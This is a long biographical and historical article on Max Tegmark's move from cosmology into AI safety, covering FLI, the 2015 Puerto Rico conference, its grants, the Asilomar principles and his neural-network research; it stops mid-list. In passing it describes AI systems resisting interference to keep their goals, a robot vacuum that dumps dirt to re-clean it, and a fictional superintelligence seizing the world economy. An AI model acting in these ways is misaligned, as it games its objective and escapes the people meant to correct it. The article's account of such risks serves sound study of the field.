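# Max Tegmark's move from cosmology into AI safety

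## Tegmark's career before AI, and how to judge his influence

Max Tegmark is a Swedish-American physicist and professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). For about 25 years he worked on cosmology, the study of the universe as a whole, and on quantum physics. In 2014 he cofounded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from technology. Around 2016 he turned his MIT research group to machine learning, in which programs adjust themselves to fit data. Most of today's artificial intelligence (AI) is built this way.

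Since then he has tried to influence AI researchers in two ways. His group publishes technical work on how AI systems compute their answers and on how to prove that software is safe. FLI organizes conferences and campaigns, awards grants and publishes open letters. A researcher can use the papers and ignore the campaigns, or sign the letters without reading the papers, so the two kinds of influence should be judged separately.

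### Physics, up to 2013

Tegmark comes from Stockholm, where as a schoolboy he and a friend sold a word processor they had written in machine code. He took degrees there in economics and physics. According to MIT's short biography, *Max Tegmark*, he then earned a doctorate at Berkeley in 1994, held research posts in Munich and Princeton, got tenure at the University of Pennsylvania, and moved to MIT in September 2004.

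His specialty was precision cosmology, which involves finding the values of a cosmological model's parameters, such as the universe's expansion rate and matter density, that fit the observations. Much of the evidence comes from the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang whose temperature varies slightly across the sky. More comes from surveys that map the positions of galaxies. Both produce large, noisy datasets. Closer to Truth's *Max Tegmark* credits him with analysis tools that draw on information theory, the mathematics of how much a measurement can reveal.

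Eisenstein, Hu and Tegmark showed in *Cosmic Complementarity* (1998) how much cosmologists could gain by combining the two sources. Measurements of the microwave background give a precise value for the product Ωₘh², where Ωₘ is the density of matter and h is the expansion rate (the Hubble constant, H₀) in units of 100 kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years). But they don't separate the two factors well, because different combinations of Ωₘ and h can produce almost the same pattern of spots.

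The way out is a standard ruler, something whose true length one knows. Before the first atoms formed, sound waves ran through the hot gas that filled space. They stalled when the gas cooled, after covering a fixed distance, and left a faint preferred spacing in the later distribution of galaxies. With illustrative numbers, the method runs like this:

1. Use the microwave background to work out conditions in the early universe, and from those the length of the ruler: say 150 megaparsecs.
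2. Find the same spacing in a galaxy survey. Surveys record how far expansion has stretched each galaxy's light, so the spacing comes out as a difference in speed: say 9,750 kilometres per second. Dividing by 150 gives H₀ = 65.
3. Put h = 0.65 into the known product Ωₘh². If the product is 0.148, then Ωₘ is 0.35.

The three forecast that one planned satellite alone would measure H₀ with an error of 23 on a value of 65. Adding the Sloan Digital Sky Survey cut the forecast error to 2.9. They calculated these figures with the Fisher matrix, which measures how sharply a model's fit worsens as each parameter moves from its true value, and so gives the smallest error any analysis can achieve. The result also depended on how much of all matter was ordinary atoms. If the share was 1.4 per cent instead of 14, the combined error rose to 12. The actual share was large enough for a team under Eisenstein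 to find the spacing in the Sloan data in 2005, and cosmologists have used it to measure distances ever since.

Tegmark is equally known for a much stranger idea, the mathematical universe hypothesis, which he set out in papers from 2007 and in a popular book of January 2014. In *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes it as the claim that physical and mathematical existence are the same thing, so that our world is one more mathematical structure alongside the dodecahedron. Under this hypothesis, every other mathematical structure also exists as a universe of its own.

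The mathematician Edward Frenkel, reviewing the book for *The New York Times*, wrote that parts of it passed off "science fiction and mysticism" as science. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit (2014) was blunter, describing Tegmark's career in a piece titled *Our Mathematical Universe* as a mix of reputable science and "grandiose nonsense". The critics' main complaint was that no observation could count against the idea. Tegmark's proposed test was to look for a physical phenomenon that mathematics cannot describe, but even the cosmologist Andreas Albrecht, who liked the book, thought that test was meaningless.

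An AI researcher who knew of Tegmark in 2014 probably knew him from this book or from television. Scientific American's *Max Tegmark* mentions his nickname, "Mad Max", his appearances in dozens of science documentaries, and his share in *Science* magazine's top breakthrough of 2003 for work on the Sloan survey.

Some of this experience would carry over to AI. Tegmark had long practice in extracting a few meaningful numbers from noisy data, and a physicist's habit of expecting a simple law to underlie the data. He also had experience running an institute and conferences. Edge's *Max Tegmark* lists him as scientific director of the Foundational Questions Institute, which funds research on the foundations of physics, and Aaronson called him "a wonderful conference organizer" with a gift for finding common ground with opponents.

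Tegmark had no degree or post in computer science and no standing in the field. The author notes to *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) show the contrast with his co-author Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had co-written the standard AI textbook. They describe Tegmark as a physicist applying "physics-based techniques". At the time, he relied on other people's authority to defend himself. In *Let's Get Prepared!*, Tegmark (2015) answered the charge that "AI worriers" don't understand computers only by saying that AI researchers at a conference had laughed hard at it. Physicists had doubts as well. In *Max Tegmark*, an early 2021 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he recalled that MIT colleagues had been polite about the switch but wondered whether he had lost his mind.

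### His reasons for moving

The public record starts in May 2014 with *Stephen Hawking*, a newspaper article by Tegmark and three others (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. In a passage quoted by Wei in *We should take Skynet seriously*, they also complained that little serious research was being done outside a few small nonprofits. They listed four, including FLI.

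That September, Tegmark (2014) wrote a more searching essay, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, questioning the hope that people could secure the future by building a superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work) with the goal of protecting humanity. He traced this hope to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. It relies on the argument that an AI with almost any goal will try to keep that goal, because an AI whose goal changed would stop pursuing the original one. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, later Tegmark's co-author, had helped develop this argument.

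Tegmark doubted this. As an AI improves its understanding of the world, it may find that its goal makes no sense. In his example, an AI with the task of getting as many souls as possible into heaven learns that there are no souls. An AI may also understand its goal and still sidestep it, much as people use contraceptives although evolution shaped them to reproduce. He also argued that the only goals sure to stay well defined, however much the AI learns, are ones about physical quantities such as energy or the arrangement of particles. Nobody has found such a goal that also guarantees human survival.

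The essay offers no experimental evidence and relies heavily on the contraception analogy. As it explains, evolution gave people various appetites but no explicit aim of having descendants; a designer might do better. Still, the essay predates his group's change of field, so it is better evidence of Tegmark's motives than anything he recalled afterwards.

The later version is in the Future of Life Institute's *Max Tegmark*, an undated researcher profile. Tegmark writes there that AI will be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity. He would trust a superintelligence only if he could prove it beneficial, because however smart it is, "it can't do the impossible". His group therefore tries to turn "black-box" systems, whose workings nobody can follow, into what he calls intelligible intelligence.

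Tegmark gave more ordinary reasons in an interview with FLI about his second popular book (Davey, *Transcript*, 2017). He had seen the universe and the mind as the two great mysteries since his teens, tenure at MIT let him choose his topics, and FLI was already taking up so much of his time that he "might as well align it" with his research. On the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, *#133*, 2022), he added that he had made a New Year's resolution to stop complaining about problems unless he put some time into fixing them. He says he made it on January 1, 2015 and that it led him to start FLI, but FLI already existed by then, so he probably meant 2014.

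### The basic ideas of the technical work

A **neural network** is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, again called parameters. Take a tiny one that estimates the monthly rent of a flat from its floor area and its distance from a station. It first computes an intermediate number, area minus 10 times distance, and then outputs 20 times that number plus 300. For a flat of 60 square metres that lies 2 kilometres away, the intermediate number is 40 and the estimate is 1,100. The 10, the 20 and the 300 are parameters. The 40 is an **activation**, a number the network computes internally while it processes an input. (Real networks also put a simple bend between such steps, for instance by replacing negative numbers with zero; without it, stacking more steps would add nothing.)

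**Training** means tuning the parameters on examples. If the flat really costs 1,200, the estimate is 100 too low, and raising the 20 to 22.5 would fix it. In practice, the computer works out how the error over many examples changes with each parameter, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this a huge number of times. Tegmark argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the method's power comes from its smoothness. A small change to a parameter makes the output slightly better or worse, which guides the next change, whereas changing a random letter in ordinary program code usually breaks the program.

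A **language model** is a neural network trained to predict text. Given "The capital of Sweden is", it should assign a high probability to "Stockholm". Today's chatbots and agents start from such models, which are then trained further.

**Interpretability** is the study of how a trained network arrives at its outputs. The rent network takes only a minute to interpret, because its intermediate number is evidently size with a penalty for distance. Large models are harder because they have hundreds of billions of unlabelled parameters. One common tool is a **probe**, a small model trained to read some property from a network's activations. A researcher might run 5,000 film reviews through a language model, record the activations for each, and look for a weighted sum of them that is positive for favourable reviews and negative for hostile ones. If the sum also works on reviews not used to fit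 it, the activations contain that information. Probes alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

A **specification** is an exact statement, in a formal language, of what a program must and must not do. A specification for a program that sorts lists must require that the output be in ascending order and contain exactly the same items as the input. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. **Formal verification** means proving that the program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Another program can check the proof line by line.

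The sorting example shows where Tegmark's two motives conflict. A proof of safety is only as good as the specification it uses, and he argued in a 2014 essay that nobody knows how to specify the most important goal.

### How machine learning judges work, and what counts as influence

Physicists publish mainly in journals, but the most prestigious venues in machine learning are three yearly conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, to which researchers submit complete papers. A handful of reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, and a senior reviewer recommends acceptance or rejection. Most submissions are rejected. The process is inconsistent. In 2014 the NeurIPS organizers sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about 43 of them. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

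Most authors also post a preprint, a public version that needs no peer review. A popular preprint can gather hundreds of citations before any reviewer has assessed it.

Company laboratories also matter a great deal, because they own the largest models and the computers to train them. If a method never works at that scale, they have little reason to adopt it. Tegmark dislikes their power over the field. In the 2022 interview, the day before his group was due to submit two papers to NeurIPS, he compared company sponsorship of the conference to tobacco firms paying for a meeting on public health. The labs also keep much of their work private, so one of them could use a technique every day without the public knowing.

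Traction, meaning observable uptake by machine learning researchers, can therefore take several forms, and each can mislead.

| Sign of traction | How it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Accepted papers | Reviewers found the work sound and new; perhaps nobody used it |
| Citations | Many are passing mentions, and some are attacks |
| Reuse of code or methods | Trying a tool once looks much like relying on it |
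| Joint work | A co-author may have contributed little, or agree with little beyond the paper |
| Former students' jobs | Students choose their own careers, and labs hire for general skill |
| Grants taken up | Researchers can relabel work they already meant to do |
| Signatures | Signing costs almost nothing, and people sign one text for different reasons |
| Changed priorities | The strongest sign, and the hardest to trace to one person |

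Tegmark's lifetime citation total would overstate his influence in AI because it includes his work on galaxies. According to a Closer to Truth profile that describes his research as cosmology, he has more than 200 publications, nine of them with over 500 citations each.

The harder problem is that attention to AI risk rose for many reasons unrelated to him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year FLI began. ChatGPT reached the public in late 2022, and senior figures such as Geoffrey Hinton began issuing their own warnings. Most importantly, AI systems kept improving. If researchers worried more after one of his letters, that is weak evidence that the letter was the cause. Better evidence would be a researcher who credits his work for a change of direction, or a rival group that spends its own time and computing budget on one of his methods.

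## 2014 to 2017: founding the Future of Life Institute

Five people founded FLI in March 2014, none of them an established AI researcher. Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, a cosmologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, had already started the Foundational Questions Institute together. The other founders were Tegmark's wife, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark; Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype; and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard who later joined the AI company DeepMind.

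The institute's scope was also broader than AI. Its *Our history* dates the founding to May, when it launched with a panel discussion at MIT. Two of the five panellists worked in genetics. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn had also helped to found, reported that the conversation ranged from personal genetics to AI. In the mission statement CSER quoted, the institute promised "safeguarding life" and did not mention AI.

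Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek published their newspaper article in the same month, prompted by *Transcendence*, a film about a scientist who uploads his mind to a computer. The article reached far more people than a research paper would have, but three of its four authors were physicists, and they gave AI researchers nothing specific to work on.

### Why most machine learning researchers were unconvinced

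In 2014 machine learning systems could label photographs and transcribe speech, but nobody knew how to get from there to general intelligence. Researchers remembered that earlier waves of excitement about AI had ended in disappointment and lost funding. To many of them, talk of superintelligence sounded like more hype, and it risked bringing regulation.

Andrew Ng gave the best-known dismissal of AI risk in March 2015. He had led Google's early work on large neural networks and was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. He said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". He thought that even if the problem was real, it was too far off for anybody to do useful work on it. Russell later replied that humanity was in effect already planning to move to Mars, without having asked what it would breathe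 there.

Yann LeCun, head of AI research at Facebook, wrote in 2016 that people would have to be "very stupid" to let AI threaten humanity's existence. He has argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, so engineers would have to build it into a machine on purpose. The usual reply is Omohundro's argument that having goals would give almost any AI a reason to resist interference. LeCun thought engineers could design AI to avoid that problem.

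Few people took the danger seriously, and most of them were outside the field. In mid-2014, fewer than five people worked full-time on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people actually want), according to *An Astounding Year* (2015) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. MIRI employed some of them.

### The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015

Tegmark wanted people to stop arguing about how worried they should be and agree on research they could start right away. In the epilogue of his book *Life 3.0*, quoted in a SuperSummary study guide, he describes the goal as moving the conversation "from worrying to working".

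Tegmark started with the hosts of the Puerto Rico conference. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), nine of the eleven members of the scientific organizing committee worked in AI, including all three founders of DeepMind (Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Russell and his textbook co-author, Peter Norvig. An invitation from this group was much harder to dismiss than one from a cosmologist. Tallinn paid for the meeting.

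The 79 participants met in San Juan from January 2 to 5. They included AI researchers, economists, lawyers, philosophers and people from the small organizations already working on AI risk, among them Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The organizers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anybody's remarks without permission, so company researchers could admit to some concern without attracting sensational press coverage.

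The organizers also ordered the programme carefully. Saturday was for an overview and then jobs and the economy, topics that did not require anyone to accept speculative ideas. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed whether and when human-level AI might arrive, and the organizers asked them to leave machine goals and ethics for later. The participants reached the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself might rapidly outgrow human control, only on Sunday afternoon. By then they had spent a day and a half together, with more than two hours each afternoon set aside for small groups on the beach.

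The meeting also produced a short open letter and a longer paper listing research priorities. The letter's signers, who included LeCun, agreed only that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that there were concrete things to do. They did not have to believe that superintelligence was near, or even possible.

Russell and Tegmark wrote the priorities paper with Daniel Dewey of Oxford, using comments from the participants. They put economics, law and near-term engineering first. For the engineering they distinguished four problems:

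- formal verification;
- validity, or making sure that the specification is the right one;
- security against deliberate manipulation;
- control, so that people can still correct a system once it is running.

They explained that a proof about an AI agent has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". Such a proof may not protect anyone if φ is false in the real world or if ψ is the wrong requirement. Their example of a bad ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. A better requirement would be a clean floor. No proof can settle whether ψ captures what people want, because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition to check it against.

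"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" leaves advanced AI to its second half, where it compares safety research to home insurance. A modest amount of research is justified if the chance of building such AI is more than negligible, and confident denials that a technology is possible have a poor record. Ernest Rutherford called nuclear energy "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The argument was a decent answer to Ng, though it doesn't show that the research available in 2015 would be useful for machines of an unknown design.

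### The signatures, the press and Musk's money

FLI went to the press once it had an agreed text. When CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) appeared on January 11, just over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, including DeepMind's three founders, Norvig, Horvitz and Tom Dietterich, president of the main scientific society for AI (AAAI). The society's magazine later printed the letter, by then with nearly 7,000 names, beside Russell and Tegmark's priorities paper. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) gives the total as 8,600. The first 70 or so signatures are better evidence of opinion in the field than the thousands that followed, because many of the later signers worked in other sciences.

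Reporters were not allowed into the meeting, but news coverage still featured celebrities. *Phys.org*'s *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) opened with a photograph of a humanoid robot and named Hawking, Tallinn and Elon Musk before mentioning universities and companies.

Musk had attended the conference, and Tegmark describes his promise of money as its climax. He gave 10 million dollars, the largest gift FLI received until a cryptocurrency donation in 2021. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes Musk as saying at the time, "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." If he meant it, the researchers' agreement helped persuade him to fund the research, and so mattered more than any of their later signatures.

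That July, FLI worked with Russell and the computer scientist Toby Walsh on another letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By the end of the year it had over 22,000 signatures, more than 3,000 of them from AI and robotics researchers. Signing it was a stronger statement than signing the January letter because its demand was far more specific.

### Who received the grants

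FLI invited applications within weeks of the conference. Tegmark (2015) reported in *AI grant results* that it received about 300, requesting about $100 million in total. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter of applicants to submit full proposals, and on July 1 FLI announced 37 winners, about one in eight of those who had applied.

FLI's annual report gives the grant total as 7.1 million dollars, while its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives 6.5 million. The 37 recommended grants add up to about 6.7 million. Musk's gift covered most of the funding, and Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had been following the competition, added 1,186,000 dollars so that FLI could fund more of the strongest proposals.

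| Recipient | Background | Sum in dollars | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | Philosophy | 1,500,000 | A research centre on AI policy |
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | AI | 342,727 | Aligning machines with human values |
| Francesca Rossi, Padova | AI | 275,000 | Ethical limits on group decisions |
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Machine learning | 255,160 | Detecting when a system will fail |
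| Stefano Ermon, Stanford | Machine learning | 250,000 | Reliable reasoning with probabilities |
| Benja Fallenstein, MIRI | AI safety | 250,000 | Aligning superintelligence |
| Tom Dietterich, Oregon State | Machine learning | 200,000 | Noticing unfamiliar situations |
| Manuela Veloso, Carnegie Mellon | Robotics | 200,000 | Systems that explain their decisions |
| Fuxin Li, Georgia Tech | Machine learning | 121,642 | Predicting when deep networks are wrong |
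| Paul Christiano, Berkeley | Theoretical computer science | 50,000 | Human oversight of AI |
| Katja Grace, MIRI | Forecasting | 49,310 | AI Impacts |

Several of these people were already well established. Dietterich was one of the most senior figures in machine learning, and Rossi was president of the field's main international conference organization. Their participation gave AI safety a respectability that MIRI could not have provided.

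Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, was poorly represented, although it was the method behind most recent progress. Li's was the clearest such project on the list. Open Philanthropy thought the terms might have been partly to blame. Reviewers had advised finalists that requests under 100,000 dollars stood a better chance, which made a long application less worthwhile, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between the two rounds. The foundation did not get to ask those applicants why. It also found that there were considerably fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's information had implied. (FLI staff reviewed this assessment before publication, so it is unlikely to be too harsh.)

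### What four of the grants produced

Russell's group produced the most influential idea, **cooperative inverse reinforcement learning**, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2016. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what someone wants from what they do. Taken literally, this might lead a robot that watches its owner drink coffee to want coffee itself. The Berkeley group instead modeled a two-player game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on a quantity θ that represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

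This gives the robot a reason to watch and learn, because it scores well only by finding out what the person wants, and it gives the person a reason to teach. Earlier methods assumed that people behave as they would if nobody were watching, but the group proved that such behavior is not always the best demonstration. Somebody showing a robot which parts of a room matter might do better to visit several of them than to walk straight to the nearest. The formulation still assumes that the person has stable preferences and that the designers have correctly described the possible ones, so it moves the problem of specifying values without eliminating it.

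Liang's grant supported work with his student Jacob Steinhardt on a more ordinary problem, estimating how often a model is wrong on new data when nobody has labelled the right answers. Their method needs three sources of evidence whose errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. A simplified version has three classifiers answering yes-or-no questions, each equally accurate on both kinds of question. If classifiers 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they agree with probability

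p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂),

since they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose every pair agrees 82 per cent of the time. Then each must be right 90 per cent of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Three classifiers of different accuracy give three such equations for three unknowns, which is enough if each beats chance. Nobody has had to supply a correct answer. The catch is independence, as classifiers trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

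The grant for AI Impacts was among the smallest. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that the grant and $8,700 from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute would together pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. The proposal was to compare brains with supercomputers and look for sudden jumps in the history of technology, but the project became known for its survey of machine learning researchers. In 2016 Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at the 2015 NeurIPS and ICML conferences when they expected machines to outperform people, and how good or bad the result might be. They contacted 1,634 researchers and 352 answered. Earlier surveys had often polled people at meetings about advanced AI, who are not typical of the field. Two of Grace's co-authors also received Future of Life Institute grants, Owain Evans in 2015 and Allan Dafoe a few years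 later. AI Impacts repeated the survey in later years, so the grant helped start the main record of what machine learning researchers think about the risk.

The effect of Christiano's grant is harder to judge. He proposed to study systems that act as a human overseer would have chosen if consulted, aiming to keep the safety of supervision without consulting the overseer on every decision. In 2017 he led a study at OpenAI and DeepMind in which people compared pairs of short video clips and a neural network learned its goal from their choices. Companies later trained chatbots with methods developed from this one. The study is clearly related to his proposal, but Christiano was writing about human oversight before FLI existed, and crediting the 50,000-dollar grant with the result would probably overstate its effect.

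FLI's programme page lists 43 selected publications, mostly from the first year. Only four appeared in the main programmes of NeurIPS or ICML, though others appeared at respected AI conferences. Some of the work would surely have been done anyway. Ermon's ICML paper, for example, was about using hash functions to estimate probabilities, a subject he had been publishing on since 2013.

The workshops may have done more to bring people together. At ICML in 2016, Dietterich, Liang, Steinhardt and Adrian Weller of Cambridge ran a meeting on reliable machine learning with two researchers from MIRI, whose staff would have had trouble getting such an invitation two years earlier. One participant reported on the Future of Life Institute's programme page that a research community was "coalescing nicely" around these questions.

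### Asilomar and its 23 principles

FLI held its next large conference in January 2017 at Asilomar in California. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms.

Before the meeting, FLI's organizers collected published reports on how society should manage AI, compiled a list of candidate principles from them, and asked the participants for corrections and additions. They revised the list, and small groups at the conference argued over parts of it and reworded them. The organizers then polled everyone on each version of each principle and kept a principle only if at least 90 per cent agreed.

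The final list has twenty-three principles. Five concern research, including its funding and culture; thirteen concern ethics and values; and five concern the longer term. One is that teams should cooperate so that they don't cut corners on safety. Another is that, without consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI. The last is that superintelligence should serve widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity, not one state or organization. Hassabis, LeCun, Russell, OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and more than a thousand other AI and robotics researchers signed the principles.

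LeCun and Bengio signed, so FLI had reached the deep learning researchers who were scarce among its grantees. But the voting threshold limited what the principles could contain. Eleven people out of a hundred could block any principle, so a rule that would cost a large company money had little chance of passing unless its wording left loopholes. Most of the principles state what "should" happen. They include no deadlines, penalties or ways to check compliance.

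In 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt made the general objection that AI developers lacked the conditions that allow medicine to work with broad ethical principles. Doctors share a duty to the patient, have long-established professional standards and can lose their licences. The biologists' rules of 1975 had force for a similar reason, as the US National Institutes of Health soon made its own guidelines a condition of research grants. California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in August 2018, but in a non-binding resolution.

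The cooperation principle has held up worst. Hassabis and Sutskever signed it as leaders of DeepMind and OpenAI, but by March 2023 FLI wrote in its letter calling for a pause that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race". Still, critics can quote a public commitment, and the principles may have influenced later ones, such as those the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019.

### *Life 3.0*

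Tegmark's second popular book, *Life 3.0*, came out in August 2017. He classes bacteria as Life 1.0 because evolution fixes both their bodies and their behaviour. Humans are Life 2.0 because they can learn new behaviour but can't redesign their bodies. Life 3.0 could do both. The book opens with a story in which a company secretly builds a superintelligence and uses it to take over the world economy. Tegmark then describes a dozen possible futures, from a benevolent AI dictator to human extinction, without saying which one he expects.

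Russell reviewed the book for *Nature*. He thought it was far from the last word on the subject but gave a good glimpse of the hard thinking the subject needs. Russell was not a neutral reviewer, since he had co-written with Tegmark, advised FLI and received its largest project grant. The book sold well and brought Tegmark's arguments to general readers, but it contained no new technical method for machine learning researchers to use.

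### How much of this would have happened anyway

MIRI gave FLI more credit than anyone. MIRI's director, Nate Soares, went to Puerto Rico expecting to defend the idea that smarter-than-human machines might be dangerous, but found people quickly agreeing that there was work to do. In a post published the day before a fundraiser, he called the conference the turning point. MIRI had just received about $300,000 in FLI grants, so some enthusiasm was to be expected. But Soares also credited years of earlier work, and his surprise is believable because MIRI had been trying to get this sort of hearing for over a decade.

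Senior AI researchers had begun to consider AI's long-term future before FLI was founded. Horvitz and Bart Selman, both on the Puerto Rico committee, had chaired a panel on the subject in 2008 and 2009 for AAAI, the field's scientific society, and Russell and Tegmark presented their priorities as a continuation of such efforts. Stanford had just announced a hundred-year study of AI's effects. FLI sometimes claimed too much credit. Its annual report lists AAAI's first workshop on AI, ethics and society among the results of the conference, the letters and the grants, but the workshop took place in late January 2015, three weeks after Puerto Rico, and its organizers must have been planning it since 2014.

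FLI ran the first open competition for academic research on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy joined because the competition already existed. Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some winners would have found money elsewhere, but was not sure that most would. Russell, the obvious example of such a winner, had helped invent inverse reinforcement learning in the 1990s and was writing about AI risk before FLI had any grants to give. In 2016 Open Philanthropy funded a centre under him at Berkeley, and its collaborators included Selman and Michael Wellman, both 2015 grantees. FLI probably brought this work forward by a year or so and introduced some of the people to one another.

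The laboratories depended less on FLI. In June 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned worries about badly specified goals into experiments that a machine learning group could run. Two of its six authors, Christiano and Steinhardt, had FLI grants, and a third, Dario Amodei, had helped Open Philanthropy assess the first round of applications. But these three already cared about the problem, and the other three, at Google and OpenAI, had the computers and salaries to pursue it without a grant.

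In these years, researchers attended a meeting, signed an open letter and accepted funding from a donor other than Tegmark. Apart from the priorities paper, he had produced hardly any technical work on AI for them to use.

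## 2016 to 2023: physics methods applied to how neural networks learn

Tegmark's own research on AI began with the question of how neural networks can do their jobs when, by simple counting, they should be far too small. He worked on it with Henry Lin, a Harvard physicist, and David Rolnick, an MIT mathematician, and they posted an explanation based on physics in August 2016. Much of what his group tried over the next seven years also came from physics.

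### Why small networks can succeed

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick used photographs to illustrate why the success of fairly small neural networks is puzzling. There are 256^1,000,000 possible greyscale pictures with a million pixels and 256 brightness levels, compared with about 10^78 atoms in the universe. A complete rule for telling cats from dogs would have to give a probability for every possible picture, yet networks with a few million parameters do the job quite well. An older theorem guarantees that some neural network can approximate any smooth function, but that network may need to be impossibly large.

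The three argued that the functions people care about are a tiny and unusually simple fraction of all functions, because the data come from a world with simple laws. They relied on three properties of those laws:

- Low order: the basic equations are usually polynomials (sums of terms such as xy or 3x²) in which no term multiplies more than four variables together.
- Locality: things directly affect only their immediate surroundings.
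- Symmetry: the same rule holds in different places and at different times.

Suppose a microphone measures air pressure 1,000 times, and a physicist wants a formula for how probable any recording is. If the logarithm of the probability is a polynomial whose terms multiply at most two measurements, the formula has 501,501 adjustable numbers. That falls to a few thousand if each measurement interacts only with its neighbours, and to three if the same rule also holds at every moment.

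A network can compute such a polynomial with few neurons if it can multiply with few neurons. Multiplication can be reduced to squaring, because (u + v)² − (u − v)² = 4uv. For 3 and 2, that gives 25 − 1 = 24, which is four times 6. A neuron, the unit that applies the network's nonlinear function to a single number, can approximate squaring because almost any smooth curve looks like a parabola close up. It also produces unwanted terms, but these cancel when the outputs of four neurons are added with the right signs. Four neurons can therefore multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy.

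This also explains why depth helps. To multiply 32 numbers, a deep network can multiply them in pairs, then the 16 results in pairs, and so on. By the paper's formula of four neurons per number, that takes 128 neurons (the paper prints 160, apparently a slip). The paper proves that a network with only one layer between input and output needs 2³² neurons, about 4.3 billion.

All this shows that a small enough network exists, but not that training will find it, a question the three set aside. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes this objection, arguing that we need to explain how a network that receives only pixels finds a function that recognizes dogs, and that low-order polynomials don't settle that.

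The argument is strongest for data that come straight from a physics experiment. Lin and colleagues conceded that a simple law can become complicated once the observer discards some variables or measures only complicated functions of them, and a photograph does both. For pictures, they relied instead on hierarchy. An animal with a certain shape takes up a pose, light falls on it and a camera records it, and a deep network could undo these simple steps one at a time. An early response, *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse* (2016), suggested that the locality might instead come from the brain's wiring, which would force it to compute locally whatever the laws of physics are like.

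The paper appeared in the *Journal of Statistical Physics*. Tegmark entered the machine learning conferences through collaboration. His earliest paper in ML Anthology, an index of the field's papers, is from ICML in 2017. Its eight authors included Yann LeCun and the MIT physicist Marin Soljačić. They used unitary matrices, which physicists know from quantum mechanics, to build networks that process sequences. Such a matrix rotates a signal without changing its magnitude, so information from early in a long sequence neither fades nor blows up. LeCun's co-authorship is good evidence that he found the method interesting, but not that he shared Tegmark's fears about AI, which he was publicly dismissing at the time. Rolnick and Tegmark published a sequel to the journal paper, on the benefits of depth, at ICLR in 2018.

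### AI Feynman

If nature prefers simple formulas, a computer might be able to find them. Symbolic regression means finding a formula that fits a table of data. Johannes Kepler did it by hand when he worked out that Mars moves in an ellipse, after four years and about 40 failed attempts. A computer could in principle try every formula in order of length, but the number of candidates grows exponentially with length, so the search might take many times the present age of the universe.

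Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, wrote a program that looks for ways to make the problem smaller before it searches. Their main example is Newton's law of gravitation. The program receives a table with the force F in one column and nine inputs in the others: the constant G, two masses, and three coordinates for each of the two bodies. It has to recover

F = Gm₁m₂ / [(x₂ − x₁)² + (y₂ − y₁)² + (z₂ − z₁)²].

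It goes about this as follows.

1. Dimensional analysis. The two sides of a physical equation must have the same units, so the program can combine its variables into pure numbers. The nine inputs shrink to six: the mass ratio a = m₂/m₁, the ratio b = x₂/x₁, and the other four coordinates divided by x₁. The output becomes F divided by Gm₁²/x₁².
2. Polynomial fit. The program tries polynomials up to degree 4. None of them fits, because the unknown formula is a fraction.
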